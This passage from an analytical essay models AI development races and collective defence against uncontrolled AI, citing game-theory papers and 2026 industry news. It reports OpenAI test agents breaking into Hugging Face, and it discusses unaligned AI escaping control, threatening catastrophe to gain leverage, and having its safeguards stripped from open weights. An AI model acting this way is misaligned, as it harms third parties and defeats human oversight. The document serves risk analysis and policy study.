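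Suppose two developers each have a stake of 0.01, the decisiveness is 3, and the risk rises in proportion to x. In the least risky equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 0.7 per cent. If a developer with a stake of 0.5 replaces one of them, the chance rises to 23 per cent. The remaining cautious developer loosens its restrictions as far as its rival does, because staying more careful than its rival would not reduce the risk.

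Everyone being completely reckless is always an equilibrium too. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in treating the best equilibrium as the natural one, but competition makes even that one much less encouraging than Hirshleifer's.

### Why two rivals are the worst case

A developer with no rivals would win anyway, so it has no reason to take any risk. The danger starts with the second developer, but Polborn finds that each further one reduces it, provided that the highest stake is no more than 1. With two developers and a decisiveness of 3, loosening by 1 per cent raises a developer's chance of winning by about 0.75 percentage points. With ten, it raises that chance by only about 0.27 points, because the developer still has nine rivals to beat. The catastrophe is just as bad for the developer in both cases, so it has less reason to loosen when there are ten.

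When risk rises in proportion to x, Polborn's formula for the chance of catastrophe in the least risky equilibrium is

1 / [1 + N²/(N−1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

The table applies it to developers with stakes of 0.1. The last column gives results recalculated from Polborn's full equilibrium condition, which also covers large changes in x.

| Decisiveness | Developers | Polborn's formula | Full condition |
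|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 30 | 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 30 | 10 | 21% | 34% |

The columns differ because the formula only ensures that nobody gains from loosening slightly. Suppose ten developers with a decisiveness of 30 are at the 21 per cent risk level. If one of them loosens until the risk is 25 per cent, its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe jumps from 10 to 95 per cent. Its expected prize rises by 0.063 while its expected loss from catastrophe rises by only 0.039, so the 21 per cent level isn't an equilibrium. Polborn uses the formula to prove that two rivals are the worst case. Two rivals are still the worst case in these examples, but having more rivals helps much less when the contest is decisive.

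The developers would prefer less risk. With two of them and a decisiveness of 3, each has an expected payoff of −0.02, compared with 0.05 if both kept x low enough that there was almost no risk. But they couldn't rely on an agreement to do so, because a developer that secretly doubled its x would win 89 per cent of the time and add almost nothing to the risk. The agreement would need inspection and penalties, unlike an agreement to raise effort in an ordinary weakest-link group, which can be self-enforcing.

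The advantage of having more rivals also depends on the model's assumption that all developers share a single danger point. If a given x is safe for one developer, it is safe for all, so nine more developers at the same x add no risk. Real systems may fail in different ways. If ten developers each ran an independent 3.4 per cent risk, the chance that at least one would fail is 29 per cent.

### If only the winner's care counts

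*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies teams that race to build the first advanced AI. Polborn points out that in this model only one team succeeds and the others then stop. A careless team that loses therefore does no harm, and only the winner's safety choice matters.

Suppose the winner's x alone determines the risk in Polborn's contest, with the stakes still at 0.1 and the decisiveness still at 3. In equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is then 12 per cent with two developers and 20 per cent with ten, so adding developers now raises the risk. With ten developers, each wins only one time in ten, so its own carelessness has no effect the other nine times. Each therefore has less reason to be careful than it would if being the least careful developer endangered everyone.

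A careful developer can also do more to reduce the risk than in Polborn's version. If it wins, its care protects everyone, so it no longer has to match a reckless rival. Whether to welcome or discourage more AI developers therefore depends on whether the losing systems remain dangerous, which they could if several companies deploy powerful models at the same time, as they do today.

### When would rivals slow down without an agreement?

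In Polborn's model, developers choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The leader's position sets the risk, as the least careful developer's choice does in Polborn's.

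If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm slows down out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and slowing down are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the others to do. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms make slowing down easier to sustain. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

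Suppose two equally advanced firms would see their profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced, and safety advances at half their top speed. Keeping level with safety would lower their profit growth by five percentage points. According to Fudenberg and Koh's payoff formulas, slowing down forever is then worth more to the firms than racing forever only if racing carries a constant risk of disaster of at least about 5 per cent a year. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society.

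In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a clear lead resembles the leader's strategy.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm whose progress stays hidden until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The longer that response is delayed, the more tempting it is for the firm to abandon restraint. The model can't be used to test Anthropic's claim that a careful developer contributes by doing safety research, because safety in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

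### How people behave in a simplified AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The more often players chose unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. This risk had a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

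The data supported none of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

The clearest pattern came from later, exploratory analyses of 338 participants. Players had nearly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits Polborn's prediction that developers match one another's looseness, although the experiment used different incentives.

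The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for players' first choices. Even then, the p-value was 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The experiment also doesn't test whether people restrain themselves to protect others, because the danger fell only on the player who took the risk. It shows how people respond to a rival who takes risks, but not what they would do if the least careful player set the risk for everyone.

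### When a careful developer is simply wrong

A developer can also endanger everyone without being greedy or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take an action that affects all of them. Each member wants what is best for everyone but has to rely on their own judgement. If each acts whenever they think the action would do more good than harm, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, a problem known as the **unilateralist's curse**.

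Suppose five developers consider releasing a type of model that would do more harm than good. Each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one developer releases one is 41 per cent. With ten developers, it is 65 per cent.

One mistaken developer is enough to spoil the outcome, just as one member who makes little effort is in a weakest-link group. A payment or a fine can change what the low-effort member does, because that member is avoiding work or has little at stake. A mistaken developer already wants the right outcome and may have spent heavily on testing, so sharing evidence or giving up the right to act alone helps instead. If a release needed the agreement of three of the five developers, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if the developers relied on the same faulty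 tests, since they would then tend to make the same mistake.

Experts disagree about such dangers. Polborn recounts that scientists on the Manhattan Project debated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe was convinced that it couldn't, while others were less sure. If they had run separate projects, the most confident scientist would have been the first to go ahead. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may likewise have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

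### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already dominate the industry.

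Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to manage the pace of AI development together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement.

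He also announced steps that didn't depend on other companies. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next one from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each newly trained model in research on future ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

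These steps show that a developer can delay alone without giving up the race. Six weeks is about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead over Chinese developers, although it could matter more against a close American rival. But the delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors. If rivals can't observe a pause, they have little reason to pause too.

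Embedded evaluators could make such claims easier to check. Anthropic has begun working with some, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies aren't giving these evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Other critics think the slowdown is much too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe choice is to stop. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, instead of Anthropic's current 14 days. Such a law would remove the disadvantage a developer faces when it waits and its American rivals don't. EconoTimes' *Anthropic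 Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a fuller policy framework on the speed of development by that date.

Even a binding agreement might not lead to a full pause. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, an objection that would disappear if they paused too. But he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Those reasons would remain if every developer agreed to stop. Mowshowitz therefore asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

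## Which rule fits defence against advanced AI?

Suppose the rivals are humanity and AI systems that nobody controls. The defending group consists of the developers, companies and states whose choices affect how safe everyone is. Which rule fits depends largely on what happens after one of them fails. If nobody can stop a dangerous system once it exists, the least careful member can endanger everyone. If one member's safety method or defensive system can protect all the others, the best effort counts most. If uncontrolled systems have to compete with controlled ones for resources, the outcome depends on how much each side has in total.

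### The case for the weakest-link rule

Software is easy to copy, so an AI system that escapes its developer's control in one place may soon run in many others. If it can cause a catastrophe and nobody can stop it, the care that other developers took makes no difference.

Some developers give up control deliberately by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that these developers can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw it, and that anyone can remove its safeguards. If one developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, the others can't undo the release by keeping their own models closed.

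Developers already differ widely in their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports tests by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

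CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But GLM-5.2 may resist attempts to hijack it or bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open models do. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can repair it after such a discovery.

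A failure can also come from a leading developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Greater care by OpenAI's competitors would not have prevented this. But Hugging Face could defend itself, and The Next Web reports that it used the AI model GLM-5.2 in its defence. The incident is good evidence that one developer's failure can affect another organisation, but much weaker evidence that one failure can endanger everyone.

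The weakest-link argument depends on whether defenders can stop a dangerous system after it gets out. They have a better chance if the system needs a lot of computing power, acts slowly or does damage that people can repair than if it helps someone spread a lethal disease before anyone notices. Governments could also act earlier, by preventing the least careful developer from building or releasing such a system. However, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly leaves out open ones.

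### The case for the best-shot rule

Knowledge can protect people who did nothing to produce it. If one research team solved the alignment problem by finding a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, every developer could use the method, and the other teams' failures would no longer matter.

A leading developer might also protect everyone with its own AI. A system that finds security flaws before attackers do could help secure software that billions of people use, and a more advanced one might find and contain uncontrolled systems. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a similar argument for open models, saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

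A new safety method protects everyone only if every developer adopts it. Suppose three teams each have an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a method, and five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of adopting it once it is found. In this example, discovery follows the best-shot rule, since one success is enough, and adoption follows the weakest-link rule. At least one team succeeds 66 per cent of the time, and all five developers adopt an available method 59 per cent of the time, so the chance of full protection is 39 per cent. Making discovery certain would raise that chance to 59 per cent. Raising each developer's chance of adoption to 99 per cent instead would raise it slightly more, to 62 per cent.

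The tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that adoption is already a problem. Other companies know how to train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why Z.ai's model refused so few. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company has since delayed releasing its next model's weights to complete safety work.

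Even a willing developer can't apply every safety method to an open model. AISI points out that monitoring and user bans require control over access, and that people with the weights can often undo a model's refusal training. A single alignment breakthrough would therefore protect everyone only if users couldn't remove it, or if defenders could stop the systems whose users had removed it.

### How long does a leader's advantage last?

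Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index of overall capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month lag can therefore still mean a considerable difference in capability.

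Epoch published that estimate on 29 May. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of hacking ability, which puts the lag at six to seven months. The table compares these figures with results from two government institutes. CAISI's lags are based on the release dates of the closed models it found similar to GLM-5.2.

| Source | Capability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
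| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking ability through most of 2025, which suggests the gap is closing. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in overall capability was only about three months in October 2025 and was longer in May 2026. These sources use different tests, so their figures don't form a single trend.

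An average lag is also a poor guide to when open models will match a particular advance. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat these jumps. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

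Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly defenders can install a defence. Suppose a leader needs six months to install it everywhere, but open models become dangerous after four. Places without it are exposed for up to two months, and the slowest installation determines when everyone is safe. If open models took eight months, one leader's effort could protect everyone in time. The same defence can therefore follow the weakest-link or best-shot rule, depending on how long open models take to become dangerous.

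Defenders may sometimes have much less time than the lag suggests. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can thus help attackers before it protects users, even if the leader has a much better model. A lead also helps little if the leader's own system escapes control.

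### The case for the additive rule

The arguments so far treat a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a longer contest for influence over the future. Suppose unaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Christiano asks whether humans could expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

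He builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor. In it, the humans form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If each group can use its resources as effectively as the AI can, there are 100 equal players. Each should end up with 1 per cent of the influence on average, so the humans together should keep 99 per cent.

The **strategy-stealing assumption** is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous one that works about as well. "Stealing" means copying. For example, if an unaligned AI earns money by running a business, an aligned AI can do the same and pay the profits to its human owners. Christiano wants humans to gain influence they can use for many purposes, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

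If the assumption holds, influence is proportional to resources, as it would be for an additive group in a ratio contest, where 99 units against 1 give a share of 99/(99+1). Humanity would then lose a small part of its influence, not all of it, to one uncontrolled system with few resources.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. Humans can't copy the strategy of building a very capable AI if any such AI would pursue its own goals. Rohin Shah comments that he would expect unaligned systems to gain most of the resources if developers deploy AI without solving this problem. The 99 per cent case could arise if researchers had mostly solved alignment and someone still created an unaligned system, by accident or on purpose. The additive rule may therefore apply only after a best-shot research effort has succeeded and most developers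 have adopted the result.

People also use their resources for many things besides influence. If an unaligned AI with 1 per cent of all resources spends everything on gaining influence while humans spend a tenth of what they have, the AI accounts for about 9 per cent of the total spent on influence. Free-riding would also raise the AI's share, because a country that leaves defence to others may own a large share of the world's resources but adds nothing to humanity's effective strength.

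A united minority can also have an advantage over a divided majority. Suppose a coalition of unaligned systems holds 10 per cent of all resources, and each player's influence is proportional to the square of its resources. If humans compete as 90 separate groups with 1 per cent each, the unaligned coalition gets 10²/(10² + 90), or 53 per cent, of the influence. If the humans form nine coalitions of 10 per cent each, it gets only 10 per cent. In an ordinary ratio contest, where influence is proportional to resources, it would get 10 per cent in both cases. Christiano doubts that disunity would be a major problem, because people could agree to divide a coalition's gains or hold a lottery for them.

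Threats are harder to copy. An AI that doesn't depend on living things could threaten to release a plague, which would endanger humans much more than the AI. A group with 1 per cent of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy this strategy if it wants the world to survive. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is but can imagine it being a big problem. If 1 per cent of the resources is enough to carry out such a threat, the weakest-link rule applies after all.

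In another comment on the post, Wei Dai argues that an AI that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, whereas an unaligned AI can exploit them. If so, humans could have equally capable AI and still use it less effectively.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He adds that a large majority could sometimes stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it. In that case, humans could do better than their share of resources implies, if they act together and early enough.

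### Different rules for different tasks

Humanity's efforts don't all have to follow the same rule. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, assigns each rule to a different task.

They apply the additive rule to developing standards for assessing AI safety. They compare this to regulating aerosols containing chlorofluorocarbons, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety and monitoring, which every place that develops or deploys AI needs, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. The best-shot rule covers breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves. They suggest concentrating resources on such problems and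 making sure everyone can use the solutions.

Blomquist and colleagues are least convincing when they assign standards to the additive rule. They warn that AI developers may move to places with less burdensome regulation. If a developer can escape a standard by moving, the loosest country's standard matters most, as under the weakest-link rule. Writing the standard may be closer to a best-shot task, since every country can copy the best version. The additive rule fits testing better, because each additional team can examine systems that the others haven't reached.

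The next table covers six tasks. It extends the published assignment by applying the contest models, so most of its entries are inferences rather than findings.

| Task | Rule that fits best | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing uncontrolled systems | One failure is enough, but everyone's risk counts beforehand | A defence that can stop systems after release |
| Securing model weights | Close to weakest-link among those who hold the same model | An open release of an equally capable model |
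| Safety research | Best-shot for discovery, weakest-link for adoption | A method that developers want to use anyway |
| Detecting dangerous systems | Best-shot if several groups watch the same system | Places that nobody watches |
| Hardening infrastructure | Additive if each operator suffers only its own losses | Failures that spread between operators |
| Open conflict | Roughly additive | Threats, poor coordination or a decisive first strike |

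The group responsible for preventing uncontrolled AI systems includes everyone who can build or run a dangerous one. Blomquist and colleagues note that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. They worry that calling AI safety a global responsibility could weaken the pressure on the companies and states most able to act. Open-weight releases enlarge the group, because people who couldn't train an advanced model may still be able to run or modify one.

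Security follows nearly the same logic when several organisations hold copies of one model's weights. If three holders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of having their copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 14 per cent. When companies hold different models, the most capable one that thieves can reach matters most. Thieves gain less from stealing it once an open model can do the same things, so strong security is most valuable for the newest models.

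Research is harder to share than the best-shot rule assumes. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful. Understanding better how a model works, for example, could improve oversight but also help someone build a riskier system. States may therefore keep such advances from their rivals, and companies may invest less if others expect them to share the results. Testing methods, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans are easier to share because they add less to what AI can do. Countries outside the main AI rivalries could help by developing and spreading safety methods, although the states with the most advanced AI are strategic competitors.

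The rule that fits detection can depend on how a group divides its work. If three agencies watch the same system and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a danger, at least one succeeds 88 per cent of the time. If each agency instead watches only its own country, with detection chances of 90, 90 and 20 per cent, a developer who wants to hide will choose the third country and face only a 20 per cent chance of detection. This explains why Blomquist and colleagues want monitoring everywhere, even though one warning may be enough to alert the whole world.

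Protecting infrastructure is additive when one failure doesn't cause others. If ten hospitals run separate computer systems, securing one protects its patients whatever the other nine do. The weakest parts matter more if damage spreads, as in the power grids that Lou and colleagues studied. A company may produce one security fix for everybody, but each operator still has to install it.

### An example with five developers

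In an invented example, four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic system, a fifth has a 10 per cent chance, and their failures are independent. The world stays safe only if all five avoid such a release, much as a lone defender with many fronts has to hold every one. The chance of that is 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or 86.5 per cent, so the total risk is 13.5 per cent.

The table compares this product rule with two simpler ones. Under the exact weakest-link rule, the total risk equals the highest individual risk. Under the additive rule, it equals the sum of the individual risks.

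| Change | Weakest-link | Product | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 13.5% | 14% |
| The fifth developer reduces its risk to 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| The other four reduce their risk to zero | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A shared defence stops 80% of releases | 2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| The fifth reduces its risk to 1%, and the shared defence is in place | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The product rule always gives a result between the other two or equal to one of them. It resembles the additive rule when all the risks are small, because two developers are then unlikely to fail together. Starting from the original risks, if the fifth developer cuts its risk by one percentage point, the total falls by 0.96 points. The same cut by one of the careful developers lowers the total by 0.87 points. Under the exact weakest-link rule, the careful developer's cut would not change the total.

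The weakest-link rule becomes a better approximation as the fifth developer becomes more dangerous. If that developer's risk were 90 per cent, a cut of one point by a careful developer would lower the total risk by only 0.10 points, since a catastrophe would probably happen anyway. A cut of one point by the fifth would still lower it by 0.96 points. If the fifth were certain to cause a catastrophe, the others could not lower the total risk by making their own systems safer.

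The product rule also corresponds to a limiting case of the intermediate rules that Kolmar and Rommeswinkel studied. If each developer's effort is its chance of avoiding a catastrophic release, the rescaled constant-elasticity rule approaches five times the fifth root of the product of those chances as γ approaches 0, a value between the additive and weakest-link extremes. This limit ranks outcomes in the same order as the product rule.

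The laggard deserves priority here because it has more risk to remove, even though a one-point cut in any developer's risk lowers the total by about the same amount. Halving the fifth developer's risk lowers the total by 4.8 points, while halving a careful developer's lowers it by only 0.4. If both improvements take the same resources, helping the laggard is about eleven times as effective.

This priority weakens when there are many careful developers. If 40 developers each had a 1 per cent risk and one had a 10 per cent risk, the combined risk would be 40 per cent. Cutting the laggard's risk to 1 per cent would lower the combined risk only to 34 per cent. Calling the laggard the weakest link would then distract from the larger combined risk of everyone else.

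A shared defence can be the best investment even if it is far from perfect. In the original example, a defence that stops about 65 per cent of releases does as much good as cutting the laggard's risk to 1 per cent. But it must exist before the first dangerous release, and it must work against systems whose developers ignored every recommended safeguard, since the laggard accounts for most of the risk.

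### If several developers fail for the same reason

The developers' failures may not be independent, for example if they all rely on the same faulty tests. If each developer's own risk stays the same, more overlap between failures makes it less likely that at least one developer fails. If the four careful developers fail only when the fifth does, the total risk is 10 per cent, as under the exact weakest-link rule, and making the four perfectly safe would not reduce it. Failures overlap this way in Polborn's model because all developers share a single danger point.

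If no two developers could fail together, the total would be 14 per cent, as under the additive rule. If failures were independent, the total would lie between these cases. The right rule for preventing a catastrophe therefore depends partly on why systems fail and how careful each developer is.

Copies of the same model are especially likely to fail together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It would have been a mistake to treat the agents as 1,200 independent risks, because they shared the same weaknesses and may also have influenced one another through the messages they exchanged.

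Common causes become more worrying if they add to the total risk or disable the defence. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that makes all five developers' systems catastrophic and defeats the shared defence. Without the defence, the total risk rises from 13.5 to 15.3 per cent. With it, the risk rises from 2.8 to 4.7 per cent, and the common flaw accounts for over two fifths of that. Making the defence better at stopping ordinary failures can't bring the total below 2 per cent. Getting below 2 per cent would require a defence that doesn't share the flaw, which is a reason to build it with different methods and have different people test it.
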